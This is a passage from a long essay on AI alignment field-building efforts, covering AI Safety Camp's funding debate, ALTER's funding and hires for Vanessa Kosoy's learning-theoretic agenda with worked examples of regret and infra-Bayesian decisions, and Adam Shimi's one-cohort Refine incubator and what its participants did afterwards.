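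Thomas did compare one theoretical output, the post by Gillen's team, with a post of his own that had taken nine person-weeks and that he did not consider quite good enough to publish. He judged the team's post to be slightly worse and estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks. A member of the team replied that 12 to 15 was more accurate, and that they were beginners who had spent much of the time learning. The lower figure fits a team of four or five people working ten hours a week. On that estimate, the team was still less efficient than Thomas, but by much less than he had supposed.

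The donor who had given €5,000 had a much higher opinion of the camp. He had attended two years earlier, and his project was still continuing at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the safety of AI models. He thought there was a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher without the camp. He also believed that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended one. This is impressive for a program that costs so little. But he had worked under established mentors, whom later editions mostly lacked, and interpretability is experimental work. His story is good evidence that the 2022 camp could start a career in AI safety, but weak evidence on whether a volunteer team under an inexperienced lead can produce theorists.

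Some commenters also worried about Ellen, who had shared posts arguing that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. Critics called some of this material crankery. Ellen defended the argument but conceded that several of the posts had been too unpolished to share. One alumnus said that Ellen had posted similar material during his camp too, but that the program was still excellent. Since Linsefors chose most of the projects, the objection applied to only a small part of the camp.

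The deeper disagreement was over who should decide what beginners work on. Habryka wanted the camp to direct people towards research he considered useful. Linsefors thought there was a significant chance that nobody had yet had the idea that would solve alignment, and that people find new ideas by following their own interests without direction. Her view has some merit in a field where experts disagree about the basic problems, because a funder who supports only familiar directions will tend to miss an unfamiliar one that works. But this openness mostly burdens the volunteers, who have to judge the plans for themselves before they know the field. Even people who know agent foundations well can find it difficult to tell a good plan from a bad one.

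Better evidence on the alumni might have settled part of this. The organisers had commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, but the commenters disagreed about how much to trust a report the camp had paid for.

The camp was still going in December 2024, when its organisers were asking for money to pay stipends the following month and salaries for an eleventh edition. The budget plan had included no stipends, so they had evidently raised enough to aim for more than the minimum. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI, had put the camp at the top of his recommendations for donors who wanted to bring new people into the field.

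## ALTER and the learning-theoretic agenda, from 2022

In 2022 the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli charity, set out to pay mathematicians to work on the agenda of a single researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, whereas AI Safety Camp spread its volunteers over dozens of questions. The payroll never grew beyond a few people. The project's first funder went bankrupt within months and its first hire did not work out as planned, but a group that grew out of it was still publishing in October 2026.

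David Manheim, ALTER's director, began setting up the charity in 2021. Manheim (2022) announced in *ALTER Israel* that it had funding and would build up academic and policy work in Israel on preventing catastrophic risks. Besides its mathematics project, ALTER organised an AI safety conference, encouraged Israel to take part in the Biological Weapons Convention, and campaigned for iodine in table salt. Kosoy sat on its board.

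### The job

Kosoy advertised the position in April 2022. The recruit could work on any open problem in the learning-theoretic agenda, or pursue a new direction if Kosoy thought it important enough. The salary was between $60,000 and $180,000 a year, depending on the candidate's track record, and the recruit could live almost anywhere. ALTER wanted results suitable for academic publication or the Alignment Forum, but would judge researchers by how much their work was likely to reduce the risk from AI.

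The recruit would also have to get these results with "minimal or no guidance". When a reader asked how much a candidate needed to know about alignment, Kosoy answered that such knowledge was useful but not strictly necessary. So ALTER might, in principle, have hired a mathematician new to the field and left them to learn it on their own. The advertisement listed some open problems very briefly and linked to a longer article, but Kosoy warned that the article's account of them was out of date.

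### What a recruit has to learn

Kosoy approaches alignment through learning theory, the mathematics of how well a learner can do with limited data and computing time. An AI that acts for someone has to learn about the world, that person's goals, and the other agents around them. Will Petillo introduced his *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* by pointing out that people can argue endlessly about whether an AI has "goals" or "understanding" because the words are imprecise. The agenda tries to replace such words with definitions that researchers can prove theorems about.

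Regret, a basic concept in learning theory, is how much less a learner earned than the best policy in hindsight would have. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.5 per play on average and another pays 0.7. A player who knew this would play only the better machine and expect to earn 70 in 100 plays. A learner who tries each machine 20 times and then plays the better one 60 times expects to earn 10 + 14 + 42 = 66, so its regret is 4. Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If it grows like √T, 100 times as many rounds produce only ten times as much regret, and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

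Most such guarantees assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes this as unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, which is far more complex than the agent. Other agents make the assumption even harder to satisfy. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game and each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some set H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not belong to H. If Bob learns such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem and have not found a general solution.

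Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the environment. It can specify how objects move, for example, and leave open what people will do. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set K of possible environments, each with its own probabilities. The agent then chooses the policy π with the best worst-case expected utility:

max over π of min over μ in K of E[U],

where μ is an environment in K, U is utility, and the expectation is for policy π in environment μ.

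Suppose a robot can carry a tray through a short corridor full of people or go the long way round. It knows how its wheels work but not whether people will move out of its way, so K contains two environments.

| Policy | People step aside | People stand still | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Long way round | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The infra-Bayesian rule selects the long route, which guarantees at least 5. An ordinary Bayesian agent would assign probabilities to the two environments. If it gave each 50%, the corridor would be worth (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and the long route (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5, so it would take the corridor. In the theory, K also contains every mixture of the two environments, but this does not change the answer, because a policy's expected utility in a mixture lies between the two numbers in its row.

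The rule may look too pessimistic. If people do step aside on 100 trips, a robot that always goes the long way earns 600, which is more than the 500 its hypothesis guaranteed but less than the 1,000 it would have earned using the corridor. Appel and Kosoy answer that the agent should have several hypotheses and perform well under every true one. One hypothesis might be that people always step aside, which makes the corridor worth 10 a trip. If that hypothesis is true, an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis has to earn close to 10 a trip in the long run, so it must discover that the corridor is safe.

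Regret here means the shortfall from the best guaranteed value, not from the best policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy changed the standard because in some problems of this kind, regret measured in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the task. The new standard still depends heavily on the choice of K. If K contained an environment in which every policy earned nothing, all policies would have the same worst case, so the rule would rank them equally.

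A recruit therefore needs probability theory, convex geometry, the theory of online and reinforcement learning, and some computational complexity, as well as Kosoy's own concepts. Much of the material for learners appeared after the first hire. Kosoy published an overview of the agenda in April 2023, a reading list that November, and video lectures in October 2024, according to the list of posts on her profile. LessWrong lists the overview alone as a 56-minute read, which presumably doesn't include time to work through the mathematics.

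### The hires

ALTER hired the mathematician Vadim Weinstein in 2022. In its year-end update, ALTER was excited about the potential progress but was looking for money to replace his grant because the funder had collapsed. By mid-2023, ALTER was listing its first hire for the agenda among its missteps, as "not as successful as hoped". It gave no details. The outcome is weak evidence about the person, because he had little guidance and had lost the source of his salary.

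As remedies, ALTER proposed that Kosoy provide more interaction and guidance, and hire people only once she understood their concrete plans. ALTER also considered a research manager critical to expanding the work, but had no money for one. These proposals differed considerably from the job advertisement, which had required independence.

ALTER had meanwhile started a contest that let candidates show their work before being hired. In September 2022 it offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before October 1, 2023. Eligible topics included the mathematical properties of a proposed definition of intelligence and formal models of how an AI could learn human values. Kosoy explained in *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* that she would pick three finalists for a panel consisting of herself, Appel, Adam Shimi and Daniel Filan. Each judge could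 give up to four points, and ALTER would award the prize only if a finalist scored at least 12 out of 16.

The "fast track" in the title meant that ALTER would consider the winners for a research position, with no guarantee, although Kosoy made it clear that she badly wanted such hires. She had promised to announce the winner publicly, but her posts up to June 2025 do not include an announcement, and ALTER's updates do not connect either of its next two hires with the contest.

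These were Gergely Szucs, whom ALTER reported as a new hire at the end of 2023, and Alex Appel, whose hiring ALTER announced in mid-2024. Both worked for a separate American project, not for the Israeli charity itself. The project was not a legal charity of its own, so AshGro, its fiscal sponsor, handled its money and employment. According to the donation page *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, Kosoy managed the research and Manheim the operations.

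Szucs worked on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's theory of how an agent should reason about a world it is part of, and wrote a post applying it to the interpretation of quantum physics. Appel and Kosoy had introduced infra-Bayesianism in a series of posts in 2020, and Appel joined ALTER's payroll while MIRI was moving away from mathematical research. ALTER's effort had begun as a way to bring a new mathematician into the agenda, and two years later it was also a way to keep one of the few people who already knew it.

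Newcomers could still learn the agenda elsewhere. Kosoy advertised an agent-foundations track at MATS in October 2023, and by the following summer her scholars had produced work on the running time of "string machines", a formalism from her agenda, and on bargaining between infra-Bayesian agents. She supplied the problems but did not run the program. ALTER also collected the names of well over 100 people interested in mathematical alignment, evidently far more than there were salaries for, and began to put them in touch with each other.

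### The money

The advertised post depended on a grant from the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund gave ALTER $320,000 in total, and eJewishPhilanthropy's *Checking in* reported that the FTX donation was about as large as the charity's annual budget. When FTX failed that November, ALTER moved the money to a separate account and stopped spending it. Its bank also blocked payments from international organisations because of the FTX grant, so ALTER could not collect grants that other funders had already promised. The problem was largely over by mid-2023.

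ALTER later settled with the FTX estate and returned the money it had not spent. It had already spent or committed about a third of the grant. If that was a third of the full $320,000, ALTER kept about $107,000 and returned about $213,000.

The EA Forum reference page *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* lists ALTER's main grants under July 2022, but Manheim updated the page in May 2024 and the totals include grants from 2023. An earlier version listed $400,000 from SFF, and the later one lists $423,000. The $23,000 difference matches a grant that ALTER announced at the end of 2023.

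| Source | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, 2022 | $320,000 | ALTER's work, including the first mathematician; about two-thirds went back |
| SFF, by 2022 | $400,000 | ALTER as a whole |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $316,900 | Learning theory and mathematical alignment |
| SFF, 2023 | $23,000 | An addition to the Lightspeed grant |
| EA Funds, by May 2024 | Over $150,000 | Several grants to ALTER |
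| Donor lottery, 2023 | Not public | A researcher for Kosoy's agenda |
| ARIA, from 2024 | Not public | Kosoy and the American team |

In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a random draw decides which of them directs it. The winner of one such lottery promised ALTER money that replaced the Future Fund's support for the researcher, and the American project took over its management. Lightspeed Grants, a fast grant round, restricted its grant to learning theory, so it did little for ALTER's other work. The charity entered 2024 with a funded mathematics project but not enough money to fully cover its own core operations.

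The next funder was the British agency ARIA. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to develop mathematical languages in which people could describe an AI's environment, including their uncertainty about it, and then check proofs that the AI would behave safely there. Hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified are an obvious candidate for this. ALTER explained at the end of 2024 that AshGro held the ARIA contract and paid ALTER as a subcontractor. ALTER used the money to employ Kosoy, who also led the American team, and to cover a little of Manheim's time. This indirect arrangement allowed the British government to fund one small group in two other countries.

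In its *Safeguarded AI* programme, ARIA now lists the project as closed, along with six of the other 21 projects in the same theory strand. ARIA has since turned the programme towards cybersecurity and a wider set of mathematical tools, but it said when announcing the change that existing contracts in this part of the programme would stay as they were. The contract therefore more likely reached its planned end than was cut short by the change.

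ALTER itself was in a weaker position by then. Contracts with ARIA and the RAND Corporation accounted for almost all its expected income in 2025, and it did not know whether they would continue past October. SFF gave it a small preliminary grant and nothing in the main round. One SFF grantor thought Israel was not a priority, and another found organisations with several purposes harder to evaluate. Neither objection applied very well to the mathematical research, which ALTER was already separating from its other work.

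### From LTER to CORAL

The project was almost certainly renamed the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), since CORAL's donation page has the same description of its purpose as the older LTER page. Appel's 2025 paper with Kosoy lists CORAL as Appel's affiliation.

The group's results were slow to appear. In mid-2024, ALTER described the learning-theory work as promising but reported "no additional concrete outputs". The main formal result of that spring was Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a learner who repeatedly chooses among options, as with the slot machines, but faces an adversary who picks the outcome probabilities from a set attached to each option. For one broad class of such problems, Kosoy gave an algorithm and proved a limit on its regret.

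Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper extended the theory to a much wider range of decisions, including some reinforcement learning. It also improved the thesis's bound on regret, which now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class rather than its square. But the paper's algorithms could take impractically long to run. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case with linear constraints.

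The simpler version in their paper shows how a cautious learner can still explore. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the average outcomes it currently guesses are possible. The ellipsoid starts small, so it leaves out many bad outcomes. The learner picks the option with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid, which tends to favor untested options. It repeats that option for n rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

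Ignoring constants and logarithms, this learner's regret is at most about n + T/√n. Long blocks waste rounds on bad options, while short ones leave too much noise in the average. The best block length n is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order. Over a million rounds, that means blocks of about 10,000 rounds and regret of the same order. Kosoy and Pathak's full algorithm improves this to √T, or the order of 1,000, which no algorithm can beat by more than logarithmic factors. They also proved that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so these almost certainly have no fast algorithm. They call their work a small step towards efficient learners that might help with alignment.

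These results build on one another, as a research agenda is meant to allow. The thesis posed a problem and bounded the regret, Appel helped generalise and tighten the result, and Pathak helped make part of it computable. This work doesn't yet show how to align an AI, but it does show that people other than Kosoy can learn enough of the agenda to add to it. Appel, however, had been working on it for about five years by the time of the 2025 paper.

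There are also signs of interest from people not on the payroll. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, cites string machines and another of Kosoy's formalisms in a question about learning guarantees for agents that could run on real hardware. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with standard ones. Infra-Bayesian agents are built to maximise worst-case performance, so one would hope to see an advantage there, and the comparison is less informative about how they perform in other cases.

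### Whether a payroll lasts longer

The group still existed in October 2026, about four and a half years after the advertisement. MIRI's workshops for programmers lasted about two years, and its summer program ran for five summers. But AI Safety Camp and the Prague summer school are both older than ALTER, and the school was still running in 2026, so employing staff did not guarantee that a group would last longer than a cohort program.

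Kosoy's own commitment was most of what lasted. MIRI and the LTFF supported her directly, so she could continue when the money for an employee disappeared. She later became a PhD student at the Technion in Haifa and describes her doctoral research and her work for ALTER and CORAL as the same thing. The employees changed more often. Szucs was on the payroll in mid-2024, but he had left the team by the time Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, asked donors on Manifund to pay for a third researcher to join her and Appel. Unlike a course, which needs participants, a group like this can keep working on its agenda with only one person.

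It was also expensive for the number of people it trained. Kosoy told donors that the group had spent about $400,000 in the past year, including her own grants from MIRI and the LTFF. That would have paid for almost seven budget editions of AI Safety Camp, though the camp would have funded first attempts by beginners, while Kosoy was funding sustained work by specialists. She said the new hire could fail mainly because the group might find nobody suitable or the person might turn out not to be skilled enough. Another risk was that the research direction itself might not succeed.

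The appeal raised nothing on Manifund. But Vinayak Pathak listed CORAL as his affiliation on the October 2026 paper, so the group had found another collaborator, whether or not it was paying him.

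## Refine, the one-cohort incubator of 2022

Adam Shimi's incubator, Refine, paid five people to develop new approaches to alignment from August to October 2022. Shimi was looking for people who might create their own research agendas, as Vanessa Kosoy had, while ALTER was looking that year for a mathematician to work on Kosoy's. Refine ran only once. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (November 2022), Shimi concluded that none of the five had succeeded by his original standard and said he had no plans for another cohort.

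Shimi ran Refine as an employee of Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in late 2021. Conjecture provided offices in London and handled logistics, while the LTFF paid for the cohort. Participants did not have to work on Conjecture's research or Shimi's.

### Why Shimi wanted an incubator

Shimi had set out his reasoning in July, in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought no existing approach to alignment was likely to solve the whole problem. He expected many of them to be "productive mistakes", wrong ideas that later researchers can build on. He also thought the history of science showed that hard problems are usually solved by many partial attempts from different directions, and seldom by one genius. He cited Hasok Chang's book on how chemists worked out the composition of water. He therefore wanted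 many more people working on alignment, from angles that nobody had tried.

The comparison with chemistry is weak in one respect, because chemists could run experiments until some of their rival theories failed. Conceptual alignment researchers mostly cannot, so they might produce twenty new approaches without settling which are right. Shimi knew that such ideas were difficult to judge, and the team he led at Conjecture studied how researchers make progress on problems like this one.

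He saw three obstacles for anyone who wanted to try something new. One was that nearly every route into conceptual research meant learning from someone who already did it, and newcomers absorbed their mentor's picture of the problem along with the technical knowledge. A student of Kosoy's, for example, would learn to treat alignment as a question about what a learner can guarantee, and might then find it hard to approach it any other way.

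Many beginners were also put off by the belief that they had to read all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, and have a background in machine learning. Shimi considered this mistaken. He thought that a few key ideas mattered more than complete reading, and that a lot of good conceptual work used only basic mathematics. John Wentworth held nearly the opposite view, that a newcomer needs the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. The two may have had different work in mind, since proposing a new way to oversee an AI probably doesn't require much mathematics, while contributing to infra-Bayesianism does.

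The remaining obstacle was a lack of feedback. Even established researchers got few useful comments on the Alignment Forum, and beginners got almost none. Beginners could ask a researcher directly, but most did not know one. One such beginner, a reader of Shimi's July post, had an idea about penalising an AI for acquiring extra computing power but did not know where to post it. Shimi gave some quick criticism and recommended AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers.

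Other programs already existed, and Shimi explained why he thought each left a gap.

| Program | What it did | What Shimi thought was missing |
|---|---|---|
| SERI MATS | Trained people to work on established agendas, like an "accelerated PhD" | Freedom from the mentor's picture of the problem |
| AI Safety Camp | Put volunteers into project teams | Detailed feedback in the early editions; new directions in the latest one, which resembled MATS |
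| PIBBSS | Brought researchers from other disciplines into contact with alignment | A direct attempt to produce new conceptual researchers or approaches |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | Taught a course | Research, and independence from the views of Richard Ngo, who shaped the course |

Refine was to have a "generalist mentor" instead of specialists, someone who understood the alignment problem well and could see both merits and faults in almost any approach. This would also save the time of the few established researchers. But a generalist also has his own view of the problem, so Shimi risked replacing the influence of existing agendas with his own. He was the only mentor, and the program opened with material on the philosophy of science and his ideas about how to study alignment.

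### Three months in France and London

Shimi modelled Refine on startup incubators such as Y Combinator. His main criterion for applicants was resourcefulness, which he took from Y Combinator's co-founder, Paul Graham. Graham had called good founders "relentlessly resourceful" because they keep trying new things when they cannot know in advance how hard a problem will be. Shimi looked next for access to unusual ideas, and last for an understanding of alignment. He assumed that anyone who applied would have some understanding already, and he worried that too much familiarity would narrow what people thought worth trying. In his call for applicants he retold a story about a juggler who took his tricks from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper-punch machine, and never from other jugglers.

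He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two had already been deeply involved in the field, two had thought about alignment a good deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Linsefors had started AI Safety Camp four years earlier.

Refine covered travel and housing and advertised a stipend of about $3,000 a month after tax. For five people over three months, the stipends would come to about $45,000, not counting housing, travel and Shimi's time. The cohort began in France because administrative problems would otherwise have forced some people to take part remotely. It later moved to Conjecture's offices in London.

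Shimi originally planned to spend a month on models of alignment and the assumptions behind existing approaches. By July he had cut this to two weeks, with a short reading list beforehand that included posts by Wentworth, Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. The other ten weeks were for producing and criticising ideas.

A participant would propose an idea and discuss with Shimi what it assumed, where it failed and which part was interesting. If the discussion raised new questions, the participant followed them up and came back. If the idea seemed irrelevant, or neither of them could see how to extend it, the participant wrote it up and started on another. By the end, each person was supposed to have a "research bet", an idea promising enough to justify about six more months of work, and Shimi would help them apply for a grant or a job.

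Like MIRI's summer program, Refine set aside days for public writing. The first came after one week of reading and exercises, and some of Shimi's colleagues and friends posted alongside the participants. The third lasted most of a week. Shimi explained in *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* (2022) that he was mainly pushing participants to generate ideas and get some outside reaction to them, and that making the ideas easy for others to follow could wait until October.

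The AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page collects eight of the participants' posts, all by Chin, Bricman or Gietelink Oldenziel, and they vary widely. Bricman proposed tying an AI's internal representations to human ones. Chin asked whether people could treat AI safety as engineers treat other safety problems, wrote a guide for newcomers, and published a post titled *I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time*. Gietelink Oldenziel contributed a list of posts he would never write. Much of this is to be expected from a program that asks people to publish ideas within weeks of having them.

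Shimi also arranged for outside judges. Hubinger, Kosoy, Wentworth, Steve Byrnes and Ramana Kumar each agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. Shimi worried that constant evaluation would discourage people whose work might show no results for years, so he decided to judge participants only when he selected them and after the program ended. This may help explain why his final judgment was so severe.

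### Zero out of five

Shimi wanted researchers with their "own radically different agendas", and in November he judged that none of the five met that standard. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were fairly close to established approaches. One was still working out a bet, and another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (work that helps other people do research). The last felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

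Shimi did not think the program had been useless. Participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and he found some of them exciting. Some participants had become more productive at writing and others at revising their ideas, and they had met many researchers. Several of those researchers told him that the participants understood the alignment problem deeply by the end. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had helped them more than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi himself had learned a lot about management, and he remembered good moments and a supportive group. He expected most of the five, perhaps all, to make relevant contributions to the field.

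Some of these benefits are hard to credit to Refine. Shimi noted that a few participants had worked in alignment before, so they may have arrived with much of the understanding that impressed other researchers. He also mentioned that some of the feedback was negative, and he gave the positive comments extra weight because people in the field are usually so critical. That is reasonable, but it is hard to know how much extra weight they deserve without knowing how many comments of each kind there were. The survey answers are encouraging, although they came from people whom Shimi had just supported for three months and who could only guess how they would have spent the time otherwise.

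Shimi blamed the result on not pursuing the target hard enough, starting with where he advertised. He had used websites, Slack groups and Discord servers popular with effective altruists and rationalists, the two communities that already supplied most alignment researchers. He pointed out that he was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist that way. The cohort varied in nationality but not in background. PIBBSS had tried harder to recruit across disciplines and still had trouble reaching the social sciences.

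He also thought he should have selected more strictly. To do independent conceptual research straight after the program, a person had to:

- want to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible;
- be able to bear the emotional and material difficulties of working independently;
- generate their own ideas;
- make mistakes and change their mind.

Most of the five did well on these traits, but each had at least one that needed work. In the spring and summer, Shimi's criteria had put resourcefulness and strange ideas first, whereas two of the new traits concern a person's readiness for a particular kind of life. This would have made wider recruitment harder, because a sociologist who has never heard of the Alignment Forum is less likely to want to start on conceptual alignment right away, or to accept an uncertain income for it.

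Finally, he thought the early weeks had too little structure. He and the participants had mostly discussed two of his concepts and the participants' ideas. Looking back, he would have given them explicit exercises, had them look for flaws in existing models of alignment, and taken them quickly through the state of the art. They eventually understood the problem in detail, but if they had done so from the start, he would have spent less effort working out how each idea related to alignment and more on improving it.

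This last correction brought Shimi back towards his first plan, which included a month on existing approaches. It also shows why the original aim was hard to achieve. People who know the state of the art well may start to think like everyone else, but those who don't may spend their three months on ideas that others have already tried or that have little bearing on the problem.

### Why there was no second cohort

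Shimi had intended to continue Refine. The call for applicants told people who missed the first round to apply anyway, since he anticipated other cohorts, and in July he wrote that Conjecture would prioritize repeating and expanding Refine if it worked. In November he gave three reasons for stopping. He thought that a version that properly pursued the target would take more effort, and that SERI MATS was doing a great job of producing more conceptual researchers and seemed open to some of his ideas. He also considered his own team's research more fundamental and more neglected than field-building.

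Shimi's stated reasons are enough to explain the decision. Money was not a reason, although FTX had failed earlier that month and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among Conjecture's investors.

The third reason reflected a more general doubt about whether he had chosen the right target. He argued that someone who trains new researchers leaves it to them to work out what would actually solve alignment. He thought this could make sense if there was plenty of time, because the benefits of a larger field would compound, or if the person had no ideas of their own. But he thought he had a promising plan, and he rated himself below nearly all the other field-builders he knew. He mostly had unusual ideas to offer, and he could share those without running a program.

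This is a good argument for Shimi to do something else but a weaker one against Refine, which another organiser could have taken over. It is also unclear how much the research gained from his decision. At around the same time, Conjecture moved from a mixture of interpretability, conceptual work and epistemology to an agenda called cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems that reason in human-like ways.

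A commenter on Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* asked whether there was now a gap that someone should fill with a "Refine 2.0". The commenter liked MATS but thought it was a rather different kind of program, because it paired every participant with a mentor and did not particularly encourage people to invent new agendas. MATS had also recruited almost entirely from the existing communities around AI safety, though so had Refine.

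Shimi answered that the main gap he expected MATS to leave was reaching people with very different backgrounds, which PIBBSS might manage. He had given the MATS organisers some of his material on scientific mistakes and the history of science, and expected them to use it. He also had the impression that MATS had begun to give participants a broader view of the field than their own mentor's. Refine felt less necessary to him than it had at the start. He said that when he came up with the idea, people outside America had no program they could attend in person, and no program anywhere spent much time on conceptual alignment.

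So Refine had not achieved the one thing Shimi thought MATS would not replace. He said little about the commenter's point on new agendas, though producing them had been the reason for starting Refine. Four months earlier he had argued that MATS could not produce them because its participants learned to see alignment as their mentors did. A broader introduction to the field would reduce this problem but not remove it. Another commenter, who had been in the MATS pilot of 2021–22, recalled that it was more open-ended than the later rounds, which had become more like apprenticeships. If that is right, MATS was moving away from Refine's approach while Shimi was leaving this work to MATS.

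### The five participants since 2022

Gietelink Oldenziel now has the largest organisation. He belonged to the core team of Timaeus, a research group that announced itself in late October 2023 (Hoogland, 2024, *Timaeus's First Four Months*). Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn, to study how structure develops inside a model during training. He was responsible for strategy and outreach while studying for a doctorate at University College London. Timaeus credited its research agenda to Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, rather than to him.

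Gietelink Oldenziel then turned to bringing theorists together. His profile lists posts announcing the first ILIAD conference, in June 2024, and agent-foundations meetings at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026. He is now executive director of Iliad, which started in May 2025 and had 15 to 20 full-time staff by the late summer of 2026. Iliad runs courses and conferences and also supports new "research bets", Shimi's term for what he wanted from Refine.

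Leake founded an organisation sooner. The LessWrong topic page *Organization Updates* dates her announcement of Orthogonal, a European nonprofit for agent foundations, to April 19, 2023, less than five months after Shimi's retrospective. Orthogonal's framework divides the alignment problem into two parts. Researchers would first write down a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it. They would then design an AI that takes such a goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. Orthogonal's best candidate for the goal was a proposal called QACI.

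This is the closest any of the five came to Shimi's target, because Leake had an agenda and was recruiting other people to work on it. It is debatable whether the agenda was radically different, since Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's view of AI risk and wanted to discuss its research and strategy with MIRI. One commenter at first dismissed the project as too much like MIRI's and likely to fail for similar reasons. After reading its more important posts, the commenter still gave it a low chance of making a difference, but thought the ideas were unusual enough to justify donating $15,000. Leake also hoped to run a fellowship if she could raise the money. It is unclear whether Orthogonal was still active in 2026.

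Linsefors continued to organise AI Safety Camp. When the camp raised money for its eleventh edition, the organisers announced that she would take a break and stay on as an adviser. Her preference for letting newcomers follow their own interests resembles Shimi's argument for Refine, but she had started the camp long before she joined his cohort, so the camp did not result from Refine.

Bricman moved towards the more practical problem of how to test what an AI knows without publishing the answers. One way is to publish only a hash of each answer, a string that is easy to compute from the answer but practically impossible to turn back into it. Anyone could then check an AI's answer by hashing it and comparing the hashes. A cheat could still hash a long list of likely answers until one matched, so Bricman made the hashing slow. With his settings, one core of a modern processor would need a couple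 of years for a million guesses, or about a minute for each. This work is useful to people who evaluate AI systems, though it isn't a new agenda for alignment. It is unclear what Chin did after the posts of 2022.

Two of the five have founded or taken charge of an organisation in the field since Refine, and a third went on running one she had started earlier. Shimi's prediction that most of them would contribute was good. His score is harder to improve, because Gietelink Oldenziel's success has been in helping other researchers, which Shimi had deliberately left out of the target. Leake might raise the total to one out of five, on a generous reading of "radically different".

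It is also uncertain how much Refine contributed to either career. Leake's earlier posts had already impressed at least one reader of her announcement. Iliad's director of education says its first course owed a great deal to the network Gietelink Oldenziel had built over the years, and that around 15 people from it helped write the curriculum. Refine may have helped a little, since Shimi had listed new contacts among its benefits, but Gietelink Oldenziel had more than three years after the program to meet people before the course began.

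The zero still influenced how others saw the program. Critics of Conjecture relied on the retrospective in their June 2023 review of the company to conclude that Refine had apparently not achieved its goals. But it was unclear what a normal score would have been, since a reader had asked Shimi whether MATS or any similar program had comparable figures for conceptual researchers, and he knew of none.

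A researcher who later discussed the program with him considered it more of a success than he did. The researcher argued that even a very well-run program would rarely produce a genuinely new direction, that most of its successes would be variations on existing ones, and that three months was clearly too short. The other person in that conversation suggested judging the program by whether established alignment researchers thought participants were well on their way to promising new directions. Shimi had recruited five established researchers who could have answered that question, but they would have been judging ideas that were at most three months old.

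## Teaching research method or apprenticing people to one agenda

Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy differed on what a newcomer should learn first. At Refine, Shimi taught people how to think about the alignment problem and let them choose what to work on, whereas Kosoy gives newcomers problems from her own agenda. John Wentworth also has an agenda, but in 2021 and 2022 he tried to teach skills that would help with any problem nobody yet understands, and he published many of his exercises.

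### Shimi's ideas about method

Refine's first week covered how science makes progress, and its second covered how to think about alignment. Shimi took the term "productive mistakes" from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who recalled that his friend Yutaka Taniyama made many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". In Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi points out that Copernicus's model of the solar system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. He recommends asking, as Paul Graham does about feeble-looking startups, what an idea could be the first crude version of.

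Shimi applied this test to Kosoy's work. He worried that infra-Bayesianism did not address how an AI could infer human values, but he thought it was well suited to agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world. A student who learned to do this would look for the useful part of an idea before dropping it.

But the habit doesn't help a student decide when to give up. One commenter was willing to bet that many ideas that looked like garbage at first really were garbage, and asked how to spot the exceptions early. The commenter added that historians can count an idea as a success if it solved any important problem, whereas alignment researchers need ideas that help with alignment.

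Shimi's other main lesson, a stricter one, was epistemological vigilance. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without noticing, and explains why each might fail for a very powerful AI. Shimi took the phrase from three French sociologists, who had borrowed it from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. The sociologists wanted researchers to keep stating and questioning the assumptions behind their methods.

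| Assumption | Where it helps | Why it might fail for powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| The problem has known bounds | A bridge designer knows roughly what loads to expect | Nobody knows how much such an AI could change the world |
| Researchers can experiment on the thing itself | Fluids, chemicals, computers | The systems in question did not exist in 2022 |
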